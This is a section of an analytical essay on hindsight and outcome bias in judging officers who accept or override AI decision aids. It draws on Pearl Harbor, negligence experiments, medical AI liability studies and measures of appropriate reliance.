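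People's belief that they could have foreseen an event depends on how easy it feels to explain, and on pride. In several experiments, people who had to give two reasons for what happened showed more bias than people who had to give ten, because finding ten was hard and the difficulty made the result seem less certain. Pride often leads people who had control over a failure to insist that nobody could have seen it coming, and leads bystanders to claim they knew it all along. If this holds for military reviews, the officer will understate how foreseeable a failure was and the reviewer will overstate it, and averaging their accounts will not necessarily give the true odds.

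### A flood in foresight and in hindsight

Jurors in American negligence cases must judge a precaution by what the defendant should have known before the accident. Fischhoff's students could not set aside their knowledge of the outcome in this way. Under a common test from Judge Learned Hand, a defendant is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. If guarding against a flood that would cause $1 million in damage costs $100,000, a defendant who does nothing is negligent only if the chance of a flood exceeds 10%. The verdict therefore depends on a probability that jurors must estimate when they already know the harm occurred.

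Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight bias with 76 Stanford undergraduates, who watched slides and listened to a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. In one version, a planning committee was deciding whether to pay an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if ice and debris threatened to dam the river. In the other versions, the city had not hired an operator, the river had flooded a bakery, and the owner was suing. The evidence was otherwise closely matched, and every student received the flood probability above which the precaution was worth its cost.

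Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of the students who judged before the flood wanted the city to hire an operator, while 56.9% of those who judged after it said the city should have hired one. With 76 students, those figures work out at 6 of 25 and 29 of 51, so the true gap could be from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The students who knew about the flood also rated it as more likely.

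Some of that increase could be reasonable in a real trial. *Finding Error* points out that a defendant may have known more than he admits, in which case the accident is evidence of what he knew. But the students had heard the case for and against the operator at length, and the design gave them no special reason to think the city was hiding something. The change of setting may also explain part of the gap, because voting to spend public money is a different act from finding a city liable.

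### Why telling people does little

In one of the two trial versions, the judge explained how hindsight distorts judgment and instructed the students to consider other ways events might have gone. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the students who heard no such instruction. With about 25 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But in the studies that Kamin and Rachlinski review, describing the bias, asking people to try harder and paying them for unbiased answers all failed. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect.

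Warning people about hindsight bias fails because they don't notice how knowing the result affects their judgment. They absorb the result immediately, and the facts that fit it seem important. Someone who then tries to disregard the result cannot return to the view they had before learning it, and cannot tell how far to correct. A reviewer can truthfully report having considered only the evidence available at the time, but still have weighed it in a way nobody would have then.

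Giving people something specific to do may work better, though researchers disagree. Roese and Vohs describe asking people to explain how the opposite outcome could have happened as consistently effective, provided they stop at two or three explanations. Struggling to find more, they say, makes the actual result seem more certain. But Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Conklin (2022) is more optimistic about instructions to jurors and describes one as promising in *I Knew It All Along*. Researchers may disagree partly because the measures range from a one-sentence warning to a restructured task.

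### How reviewers judge intelligence

Heuer applied this research to the CIA, where analysts make forecasts and others later investigate the failures. He argued that analysts overrate their past forecasts because they remember them as closer to the truth than they were. Investigators underrate the same forecasts because the event now looks predictable from the reports on file. People who read the reports also underrate them, because they think they already knew what the reports told them.

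The last claim is based on an experiment with about 320 people and 75 factual questions. One group saw new questions with the correct answers marked and tried to respond as if they hadn't seen the answers. On 19 of 25 questions, they gave the correct answer a higher probability than similar people would have given it without seeing the answers. A commander who accepts good advice from an AI aid could easily make the same mistake and later remember the recommendation as obvious.

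Heuer had little direct evidence from intelligence staff because analysts seldom wrote down probabilities. He found several who had put numbers on past forecasts and asked them to recall the figures. The results leaned the expected way, but he admitted they were not clear-cut. *Why Bad Things Happen*, a later CIA paper, says that critics exaggerate how well they would have handled the problem themselves.

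### The radar contact at Opana

In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff says that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, strongly influenced his dissertation on hindsight bias. On the morning of the attack, an officer received a report from a new sensor and chose not to act on it, a choice similar to deciding whether to rely on AI advice.

At 7:02 a.m. on December 7, 1941, two Army privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, saw an exceptionally large echo on the radar set at Opana, near the northern tip of Oahu. Their shift had ended at seven, but they had kept the set running for practice. The echo came from aircraft more than 130 miles to the north. The privates telephoned the information center at Fort Shafter, but the people who plotted radar contacts had just left. The one remaining officer, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was a fighter pilot on his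 second turn of duty there and had almost no training for the job. He told them not to worry about it. The aircraft were the first wave of the Japanese attack, which struck less than an hour after the echo appeared.

Tyler thought the planes were American bombers. On his way to work he had heard a Honolulu radio station playing Hawaiian music in the middle of the night. A friend who flew bombers had told him that the station did this when aircraft were coming in from the mainland, so that crews could steer by the signal. He was right that bombers were coming. A flight of B-17s from California was due that morning and arrived in the middle of the attack, from roughly the same direction as the Japanese. The privates believed they were seeing more than 50 planes, far too many for such a flight, but they did not give Tyler a number. He also did not know that an American destroyer had fired on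 a submarine near the harbor entrance shortly before seven.

The official inquiries disagreed about how much to blame Tyler. The Roberts Commission, which reported in January 1942, described an inexperienced lieutenant who assumed that the planes were friendly. In 1944, the Army Pearl Harbor Board acknowledged that Tyler was there for training but called his position indefensible, because an officer who lacked the knowledge to decide should have found someone who had it. In 1946, the joint committee of Congress mainly blamed General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, for failing to order a proper alert. The Army never disciplined Tyler.

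The Army board's criticism that Tyler should have telephoned a superior is stronger than the charge that he should have recognized an attack. The call would have taken a minute or two, so under Judge Hand's test even a very small chance of an attack would have justified it. Hindsight can still distort this criticism, because a rule requiring the call would also apply to all the other mornings when a puzzling echo turned out to be friendly. A fair reviewer would ask what officers at the center normally did with such contacts, but the center was so new that it hardly had a normal practice.

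Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the clues that pointed to the coming attack, from noise, the far more numerous clues that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. In the weeks before Pearl Harbor, plenty of evidence pointed to a Japanese move into Southeast Asia, and Short was preparing for sabotage. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", she wrote, in a passage Fischhoff quotes. The relevance ratings in his study show the same effect on a small scale, because the ending determined which facts seemed to matter.

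### Finding the warning in an AI's output

A language model can write a lot about a single decision, and much of it will be caveats. Suppose, in a variation on the reserve example, that the planning aid recommends holding the reserve in the north, puts the chance of a southern attack at 20% and lists a dozen reservations over three pages. One is that the reports from the southern bank are twelve hours old. The officer accepts the advice, and the attack comes in the south. A reviewer who opens the file will find a stated doubt and a specific reason for it, and may conclude that the officer was warned.

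If a well-calibrated system gives each of 50 recommendations a 20% chance of being wrong, about ten will fail. The same 20% figure appears in all 50 files, but nobody reopens the 40 for recommendations that succeeded.

The caveat deserves the same scrutiny. Say that a note about old reports appears in 60% of the outputs that precede failures and in 50% of those that precede successes. By Bayes' rule, an officer who read it should have raised the chance of failure from 20% to only 23%:

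(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.23

A reviewer who looks only at the failed case cannot tell whether a caveat was a real warning, because that depends on how often the same caveat appears in successful cases. If it seldom does, it would be a real warning, and ignoring it would count against the officer. No experiment appears to have tested how officers read AI caveats after a failure, so this application extends Fischhoff's findings to a new kind of text.

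An officer who overrides the aid may be more exposed to hindsight bias than one who accepts its advice. After a failed acceptance, the reviewer has to search the output for a warning, but after a failed override the recommendation itself looks like one, because it is a written, time-stamped record of the right crossing. The radio reports that favored the south now seem like noise, if anyone recorded them. Yet the same file could help the officer if it includes a probability. If the aid gave the north only a 55% chance, the reviewer can see that it had hardly ruled out the south, without having to reconstruct the odds.

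### How the altered odds change the verdict

Hindsight bias can lower the rating of a decision even when the reviewer applies the right standard. In the original reserve example, sending the reserve south was sound because the officer put the chance of a northern attack at 35%, below half. A reviewer who knows that the attack came in the north must estimate that same chance.

The reviewer's verdict could depend on which of Fischhoff's averages is used. Adding his mean shift of 10.8 percentage points to the officer's 35% gives 45.8%, and the override still looks sound. But Fischhoff also found that the odds rose by an average factor of 1.96. The officer's odds were 0.35 to 0.65, or 0.54, and multiplying them by 1.96 gives 1.06, a probability of 51%. On that estimate, the reserve should have stayed where the aid advised, and the reviewer will judge the override a mistake.

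If the odds shift by that factor, every override made when the true chance of a northern attack was between about 34% and 50% will look wrong after such an attack. One made at 20% will look as if it had been made at 33%, and so will still seem sound. When the stakes are equal, hindsight bias of average size therefore mostly affects how close calls are judged. If losing the northern crossing would do twice the harm, going south is sound only when the chance of a northern attack is below one in three. An override made at 25% would then look wrong too, because the same shift raises the apparent chance to 40%.

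Asking this reviewer to ignore the result would not help much, because the reviewer believes the rating is based on the odds. Baron and Hershey's students rated decisions higher when they turned out well, even though they could not attribute the difference to the odds. A reviewer with the same bias will mark the officer down twice, for misjudging a 51% risk and for losing the crossing. Writing a probability in the log before the attack limits the error about the risk, though the reviewer can still decide that 35% was too low.

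## Blame for following or departing from orders and advice

People may blame an officer more for a bad result if the officer overrode an AI aid than if the officer accepted its advice, because a rejected recommendation can look like a missed warning afterwards. Experiments about doctors mostly support this. People tend to judge a doctor who harms a patient more harshly if the doctor rejected AI advice than if the doctor accepted it. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment with soldiers. The closest military studies, from 1989 and 1995, are about orders.

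### Israeli officers judging disobedience

In *Either a medal or a corporal*, Lipshitz (1989) had Israel Defense Forces officers evaluate four versions of one military case. The decision-maker either obeyed orders or disobeyed them to do what accepted standards called for. Each choice succeeded in one version and failed in another, and the accounts were otherwise identical.

The officers considered the successful decisions better justified and the result of better decision-making, and they viewed the people who made them more favorably. Baron and Hershey had found much the same in students, whereas the officers were professionals judging decisions in their own field.

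The officers' evaluations also depended on whether the decision-maker had obeyed. Their expectations about how someone in that role should act affected how justified they found the choice and what they thought of the person. These expectations also changed how much the result influenced the reward or punishment they assigned and their ratings of the decision process. The result seems to have mattered more for the decision-maker who obeyed. The one who disobeyed got fairly good evaluations whether the result was good or bad, though lower marks for discipline.

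This looks like the opposite of a penalty for overriding, but the officers may have been rewarding good judgment in spite of the disobedience. The design cannot separate a reward for disobeying from a reward for good judgment, because doing the right thing always meant disobeying. Someone who disobeyed for a poor reason and failed might have fared much worse.

Lipshitz and Barak later gave Israeli officers six versions of two cases. The outcome of a case affected how well the officers thought the decision fit expectations, how good they thought the decision process was, and how much they thought the decision-maker had caused the outcome. Failure affected these judgments more than success did.

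Lipshitz and Barak also expected results to matter more when norms conflict, but the officers' ratings did not show this. Conflicting norms strengthened the effect of the result only on what the officers said they would do themselves, after they had learned what the decision-maker did and how it ended. If the finding applies to AI advice, the lack of settled norms for overriding AI would not make reviewers judge a failed override more harshly, but it might make them more likely to conclude that they would have accepted the advice.

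### Orders and recommendations

Disobeying an order is only partly like overriding AI advice. An officer who disobeys may be charged even if the battle goes well, but overriding an AI aid normally breaks no rule. Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, stresses that such systems give commanders recommendations, not instructions, and that the commander remains accountable for what follows.

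Obeying an order also shifts some responsibility to the superior who gave it. Accepting advice may shift a little to the adviser, even when the adviser is a machine. In the experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed or defied advice to behave selfishly or generously. When someone followed generous advice, participants' scores for how much responsibility shifted to the adviser averaged 37.5 for human advisers and 35.0 for AI advisers. For selfish advice, the averages were 37.8 and 35.7. The type of adviser explained less than half a percent of the variation in scores, so participants shifted almost as much responsibility to an AI as to a person. When someone defied the advice, the type of adviser made no detectable difference.

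A commander can also make overriding an AI aid more like disobeying an order. If standing instructions tell the staff to follow the aid unless they can document a reason not to, an officer who overrides it without documenting a reason has disobeyed the commander. Lipshitz's findings would then apply more directly. If the commander has said only that the aid is there to help, an override looks more like declining a colleague's suggestion.

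### Doctors who reject a recommended dose

The main experiment on accepting and rejecting AI advice comes from medical law. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system that the hospital routinely used recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

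In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors at four German university hospitals. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas American courts leave the verdict to lay jurors. Most military reviewers resemble the German experts more than the jurors, since they know the work they are judging.

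A physician who rejects standard advice ends up giving an unusual dose as well as defying the software. To isolate the effect of defying the software, the table compares physicians who gave the same dose:

| Raters | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI's advice | Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
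| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(Tacconelli and colleagues print the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

In 2020, American raters scored the physician 1.22 points lower for going against the AI, whichever dose the patient received, and 0.68 points lower for giving the nonstandard dose, whatever the AI had advised. These penalties were additive, so the physician who rejected standard advice and gave a nonstandard dose received the lowest rating.

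When the AI recommends the unusual dose, a physician who rejects the advice avoids the penalty for nonstandard care but incurs the larger one for defying the software. In 2020, American raters therefore preferred the physician who accepted the unusual dose, by 0.54 points. In 2023, the two penalties had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points and roughly cancelled each other out.

Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as its use became more common. Their raters also thought more doctors would have done what the accepting physician did, and what seems common tends to seem reasonable. Yet three years later, the American penalty for defying the AI was only a third as large. The comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly and both teams excluded many participants. In 2020, Tobia and colleagues removed 704 people, nearly all for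 failing comprehension checks, which left groups of 284 to 401. People who read about a rejection evidently failed the checks more often. The overall pattern was the same with everyone included.

On average, the German doctors rated the physician about two-thirds of a point more leniently than American adults did. They still marked the physician down by 0.76 points for giving the nonstandard dose against the AI's advice. When the physician gave the standard dose against the AI's advice, the difference was 0.24 points, too small to distinguish from zero with so few doctors. German adults marked the physician down slightly, by 0.30 points, for giving the standard dose against the AI's advice, and hardly at all for giving the nonstandard one.

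For officers, the nearest equivalent of standard care is doctrine, the published account of how an army fights. Simpson expects a commander who rejects a surprising AI plan to be able to defend the choice by citing accepted military wisdom. The medical ratings suggest that this defense would help, but perhaps less than the commander would hope. A physician who rejected the AI's advice and gave standard care was rated no better than one who followed its advice to give unusual care, except among German adults, whose ratings leaned slightly toward the physician who gave standard care.

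The law may protect decision-makers more than public opinion does. If a physician has plainly followed standard care, an American judge may end the case before a jury hears it. An investigating officer who treats doctrine as decisive could likewise end the case against a commander who followed it. The operations officer in the reserve example would have no equally clear standard to rely on, because doctrine does not settle which of two river crossings the enemy will attack.

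### Radiologists who miss what the software flagged

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested a different kind of mistake, in which a radiologist overlooks something on a scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results of the study, published in May 2025. One group of 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and another group of 682 about a missed cancer. They acted as jurors and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The percentages are those who sided with the patient:

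| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged a radiologist who had contradicted a correct AI more harshly than one who had worked without AI, but they treated a radiologist who had agreed with a mistaken AI about the same as one without it. In the brain-bleed case, agreement clearly helped the radiologist only when jurors also learned that the AI rarely cleared an abnormal scan, presumably because they inferred that a bleed missed by reliable software must have been hard to see.

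Some of the extra blame for contradicting the AI is reasonable, because a radiologist who overlooks a bleed that the AI flagged had a better chance to find it than one who received no warning. Like the caveats in a planning aid's output, flags deserve less weight the more often they are false. If half of all flags are false, a careful radiologist will correctly dismiss many of them. Jurors who did not know the error rate may have assumed that the AI was nearly always right. Bernstein suspects as much, and told Garris (2025) in *Fault Lines* that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect".

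When jurors learned that half the AI's flags were false, the share siding with the patient fell by 24 percentage points in the brain-bleed case but by fewer than 6 in the cancer case. The researchers suggest that jurors may have seen one illness as more serious than the other. Disclosing the error rates helped both the radiologist who agreed with the AI and the one who contradicted it, so the one who contradicted it still fared worse.

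A military reviewer who learns how often a targeting aid is wrong might likewise judge an officer less harshly for dismissing one of its nominations. This assumes someone has measured the error rate in conditions like those the officer faced. A rate from a desert exercise could mislead a reviewer about a decision made in a city.

In March 2026, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues published a second study of the brain-bleed case in *Nature Health*. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, they told 282 participants that the AI had correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist had seen no bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result and found no bleed either time.

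About 75% of participants (106 of 142) found a breach of duty after the single reading, compared with 53% (74 of 140) after the double reading. With groups this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the double-reading figure was nearly the same as when no AI was involved.

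AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologist rejected the machine's finding in both versions. Jurors may have given credit for looking twice, or they may have valued an opinion that the radiologist formed before the AI could influence it. The experiment changed both at once, so it cannot show which mattered. The answer would affect whether recording their own judgment first is a useful remedy for officers. It is also unknown whether a second reading would protect a radiologist who agreed with an AI that missed the bleed.

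### Why harm in every case is a problem

In all of these medical experiments, the patient suffers harm. Tacconelli and colleagues deliberately kept the harm constant because a malpractice case requires an injury. The experiments can therefore show whom people blame after a bad result but cannot measure outcome bias.

The ratings that Tobia and colleagues collected cannot show whether failure lowered a physician's rating more after rejecting advice than after accepting it. Among the physicians who received standard advice in 2020, the one who accepted it scored 5.77 and the one who rejected it scored 3.87. If raters would have given them 6.5 and 4.6 after a cure, then failure lowered each score by 0.73 points, and the gap shows only a general dislike of rejecting the advice. If both would have received 6.5 after a cure, then failure lowered the score by 0.73 points for the physician who accepted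 the advice and by 2.63 for the one who rejected it.

The missing quantity is a difference between two differences:

(override that succeeds − override that fails) − (acceptance that succeeds − acceptance that fails)

To estimate whether, and by how much, a bad result lowers an officer's rating more after overriding the AI's advice than after accepting it, a study needs ratings of both choices with both good and bad results. Raters also need to know the odds the officer faced, as they did in Baron and Hershey's gambles.

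Mowen also gave raters the odds in *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome*. In one of his two experiments, he asked people to imagine living downstream of a dam that was close to overflowing. Releasing water early would certainly flood 300 homes. Holding it would flood none if the weather stayed dry and 600 if heavy rain came, so holding was the better choice if the chance of rain was below 50%. Mowen varied that chance and, independently, whether the rain came, and found strong evidence of outcome bias. But the dam's manager always held the water, so the experiment could not compare the two choices.

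Lipshitz's 1989 study, which used officers as participants, combined following or departing from orders with good and bad results. No published experiment appears to do the same for accepting or overriding AI advice, with either soldiers or civilians as raters. The 2025 experiment on selfish behavior comes close because it varied whether people followed AI advice, but it also varied whether the act was selfish, rather than whether a gamble paid off.

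Harsher blame after failure does not always mean more blame overall. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's legal risk depends on how likely harm is as well as on how jurors react to it. In the reserve example, sending the reserve south fails 35% of the time and leaving it in the north fails 65% of the time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that reviewers of a failure behave like the jurors in the brain-bleed case and never blame a success. They would find fault after 72.9% of failed overrides and 50% of failed acceptances:

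- Override: 0.35 × 72.9% = 25.5%
- Acceptance: 0.65 × 50% = 32.5%

Reviewers would still be less likely to find fault with the officer who makes the sound override. At a 45% chance of a northern attack, overriding would remain the better military choice, but the chance of being found at fault would be 32.8% for overriding and 27.5% for accepting the advice. The two risks are equal when the chance of a northern attack is about 41%. In this illustration, the extra blame for overriding outweighs the better odds only when that chance is between 41% and 50%. Officers who expect the extra blame may choose differently in these close calls.

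### When accepting the advice attracts the blame

Doctors also fear the opposite accusation, that they let a machine decide. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist imagines a colleague who leaves a decision to the software and whose patient then dies by suicide, and expects the colleague to be at fault. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that doctors may be liable for negligently acting on flawed AI advice and, if using AI becomes part of standard care, also for ignoring it.

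The military version of this accusation is rubber-stamping, or approving targets without really examining them. According to early reports about Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to help identify suspected fighters, its operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence level its commanders had agreed to accept. Whoever set that level would then bear most of the responsibility for a bad strike, and the officer who approved the target under it would bear much less.

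None of the medical experiments tested how people judge someone who accepts AI advice without checking it. The physician in Tobia's study reviewed the patient's file, and the radiologist in Bernstein's study examined the scan. Both formed their own view, and raters had no particular reason to doubt this. The finding that people are fairly lenient towards those who accept AI advice may not extend to an officer who approved a target in four seconds, when the log shows that nobody opened the images.

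In the double-reading study, jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had visibly exercised independent judgment, even though the conclusion was just as wrong. Visible effort might also protect an officer who accepts bad advice, but no one has tested this. Overriding an aid shows that the software did not make the decision, whereas an officer who accepts its advice can show this only if the record contains some sign of thought.

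Blame may also depend on whether the harm came from action or inaction. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction, even when the consequences are equal. In targeting, accepting a nomination usually leads to a strike, while dismissing one leads to no action. If the strike kills civilians, this tendency works against the officer who accepted the nomination. Inaction can still draw blame, however. Most jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist dismissed a correct flag and so failed to raise an alarm.

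A commander could also be blamed for accepting advice that looked strange at the time. Simpson's example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. The program estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, and the expert Fan Hui at first thought it was bad, but it proved decisive. A commander who accepts an equally strange plan and loses will face reviewers who share Fan Hui's first reaction and have no reason to revise it. The American dose ratings are consistent with this, since accepting nonstandard advice earned lower marks than accepting standard advice. However, there was no sign that rejecting nonstandard advice would have earned higher marks.

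Officers who accept AI advice may not expect to be blamed, because they may feel less responsible for the decision than a reviewer who holds them fully accountable thinks they are. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, a study listed by Belgium's Royal Military Academy, found that participants reported less responsibility for difficult moral choices when an AI advised them. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices* reports that some military ethicists worry that soldiers who can blame their software will take less care.

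The reviewer's loyalties can matter more than any of this. In *The one-of-us effect in decision evaluation*, Lipshitz, Gilad and Suleiman (2001) asked Arab and Jewish participants to judge operations that Arab or Jewish underground groups had carried out against the British authorities in Palestine. Participants mostly rewarded decision-makers from their own side and mostly punished those from the other, whether the operation had succeeded or failed. Loyalty had its largest effect on these rewards and punishments and its smallest on ratings of the decision process.

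That study concerned national groups in a bitter conflict, so rivalries inside one army should have a weaker effect. But a reviewer may still sympathize with an officer from the same regiment who trusted the latest radio reports, while a reviewer from the office that bought the planning aid may sympathize with an officer who trusted the aid. The two reviewers could agree about how the operations officer reached the decision and still disagree about whether to relieve that officer of duty.

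## How often grading by results misgrades a reliance decision

Even an unbiased reviewer can misgrade an officer, because the usual measures of reliance on AI depend on whether the advice proved correct. In the reserve example, a reviewer using those measures will mark the sound override as a mistake whenever the attack comes in the north, which happens 35% of the time.

### Measures with the result built in

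*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 experiments, of which 13 measured over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and 8 measured under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). About half used newer measures that account for what the person thought before seeing the advice.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used the newer measures in a study of 46 people who diagnosed fictitious patients with help from an AI. When a participant was wrong at first and the AI was right, they recorded whether the participant switched. When the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, they recorded whether the participant held firm. They left out cases where the two agreed from the start, since the advice had nothing to change. Under the older measures, someone who independently reached the same wrong answer as the AI counts as over-relying on it. But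 the newer measures still ignore people's reasons. A participant who holds firm on a hunch scores as well as one who holds firm on good evidence, provided the AI turns out to be wrong.

Fok and Weld make two objections to grading reliance by outcome. First, nobody can apply the standard until the result is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment then went badly. Second, identical cases can get different grades. Suppose two loan applications contain the same information and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one repays and the other defaults. Under this standard, a bank officer who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately in the first case and over-relied on it in the second, although the officer could not have told the two apart.

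They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which judges the decision by who was expected to do better. In their example, a person has been right 60% of the time on a task and the AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of an answer, following the AI is sensible. In about one in 100,000 cases the AI will be wrong, and the same choice will count as inappropriate under outcome grading.

With those figures the misgrading is too rare to matter, but it becomes common when the person and the AI are closer in ability. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, an officer is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the aid will be right in 24% of cases and only the officer in 14%, so they will disagree in 38% of cases, and the aid will be right in 63% of those disagreements. An officer with no other information should therefore follow the aid every time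 they disagree, but grading by results will misclassify 37% of those choices as over-reliance.

Grading by results can also mislead trainers. Suppose the officer follows the aid in 80 of 100 disagreements, chosen at random. On average, about 30 of those acceptances will be wrong, and the aid will have been right in about 13 of the 20 overrides. A trainer who sees 30 cases of over-reliance and 13 of under-reliance will probably tell the officer to trust the aid less. Yet the officer would make the right choice about 63 times by following the aid in all 100 cases, compared with about 58 times by following it in 80.

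Schöffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, complain that researchers often confuse how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. An example from Fok and Weld shows how much the two can differ. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations are so clear that both can always tell when it is right. They accept its correct answers and otherwise decide for themselves, so both score almost perfectly on outcome-graded reliance. But Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake 50%, so Avery gets 82% of the images right and Blake 55%. This problem doesn't show in the reserve example because there are only two crossings, so rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. With five crossings, an officer could correctly reject the aid's forecast and still send the reserve to the wrong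 place.

### What strategy grading requires

To grade an officer's strategy, a reviewer has to decide whose judgment was likely to be better, and on what information. Fok and Weld list several ways to decide. The simplest is to go by past performance. If the aid has usually been right more often than the officer, the officer follows it, but a pair that always works this way can never do better than the aid alone. The officer can also consider the particular case. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, where they know it often fails. The operations officer similarly relied on reports that the aid lacked. A third way is to consider the direction of the advice. An aid that rarely raises false alarms is more trustworthy when it warns of an attack than when it gives the all-clear.

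A reviewer could therefore fault the override because of the aid's record or approve it because of the radio reports. The reports are the better basis, since they were available and concerned this battle, but the reviewer needs evidence that they existed and were reliable. Strategy grading also does not guarantee good performance. Fok and Weld acknowledge that people who misjudge their own accuracy relative to the AI's may do worse by following their estimates. The reviewer then has to judge whether the estimate was reasonable, and hindsight bias can distort that judgment.

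Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, want researchers to pay more attention to results, at least for language models. They argue that older measures of reliance suit software that picks one of a few answers. A language model may argue for both options, or recommend one with a mix of good and bad reasons. If an officer adopts the model's reasoning but rejects its recommendation, it is unclear whether the officer relied on the model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest asking whether the user achieved the goal, days or weeks later if necessary.

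They suggest calling it over-reliance when someone relies on the model and does not achieve the desired result. They would call it under-reliance when someone fails without relying on the model, but only if relying on it would have succeeded. The proposal makes sense for evaluating a product, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over thousands of users, but it would be harsh on an individual. Under this definition, an officer who accepted sound advice in a hopeless position would have over-relied on it, even if every alternative would also have failed.

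### Trusting too much and trusting the wrong advice

Guo and colleagues compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how often the AI and the person are right in such cases, and picks whichever is more likely to be right. They divide a person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from accepting the AI's advice too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from accepting it in the wrong cases.

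Suppose an officer disagrees with an aid ten times about yes-or-no questions. In six strong cases the aid has an 80% chance of being right. In four weak cases it has a 30% chance, perhaps because its data are old. The table gives the expected number of right choices for several ways of responding:

| Response to the ten disagreements | Times advice accepted | Expected right choices |
|---|---|---|
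| Override every time | 0 | 4.0 |
| Accept every time | 10 | 6.0 |
| Accept in the strong cases only | 6 | 7.6 |
| Officer A: accept in all six strong cases and two weak ones | 8 | 6.8 |
| Officer B: accept in four strong cases and two weak ones | 6 | 5.6 |

Guo and colleagues call 7.6 the rational benchmark. Their rational baseline is 6.0, the best anyone could do by treating every case the same way. Judging each case separately can therefore add at most 1.6, and they express losses as a share of that difference.

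Officer A accepts the advice two times too many but otherwise chooses as well as possible. A's reliance loss is 0.8 right choices, or 50% of the possible gain, and A's discrimination loss is zero. Officer B accepts the ideal number of times but in the wrong cases, so B's reliance loss is zero and B's discrimination loss is 2.0 right choices, or 125% of the possible gain. B would have done better to accept every recommendation. A commander who only counted acceptances would correct A but not B.

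Officer A needs a better idea of the aid's overall accuracy, and Officer B needs help recognizing the cases in which it tends to fail. Guo and colleagues found a problem much like Officer B's when they reanalyzed an experiment that used questions from the American law school admission test. The original researchers suspected that explanations had led people to rely too much on the AI. Participants did accept its advice more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept.

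Another experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's accepted its advice at closer to the ideal rate, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to accept it. In a third experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that accepting all its advice would have beaten almost everything they did.

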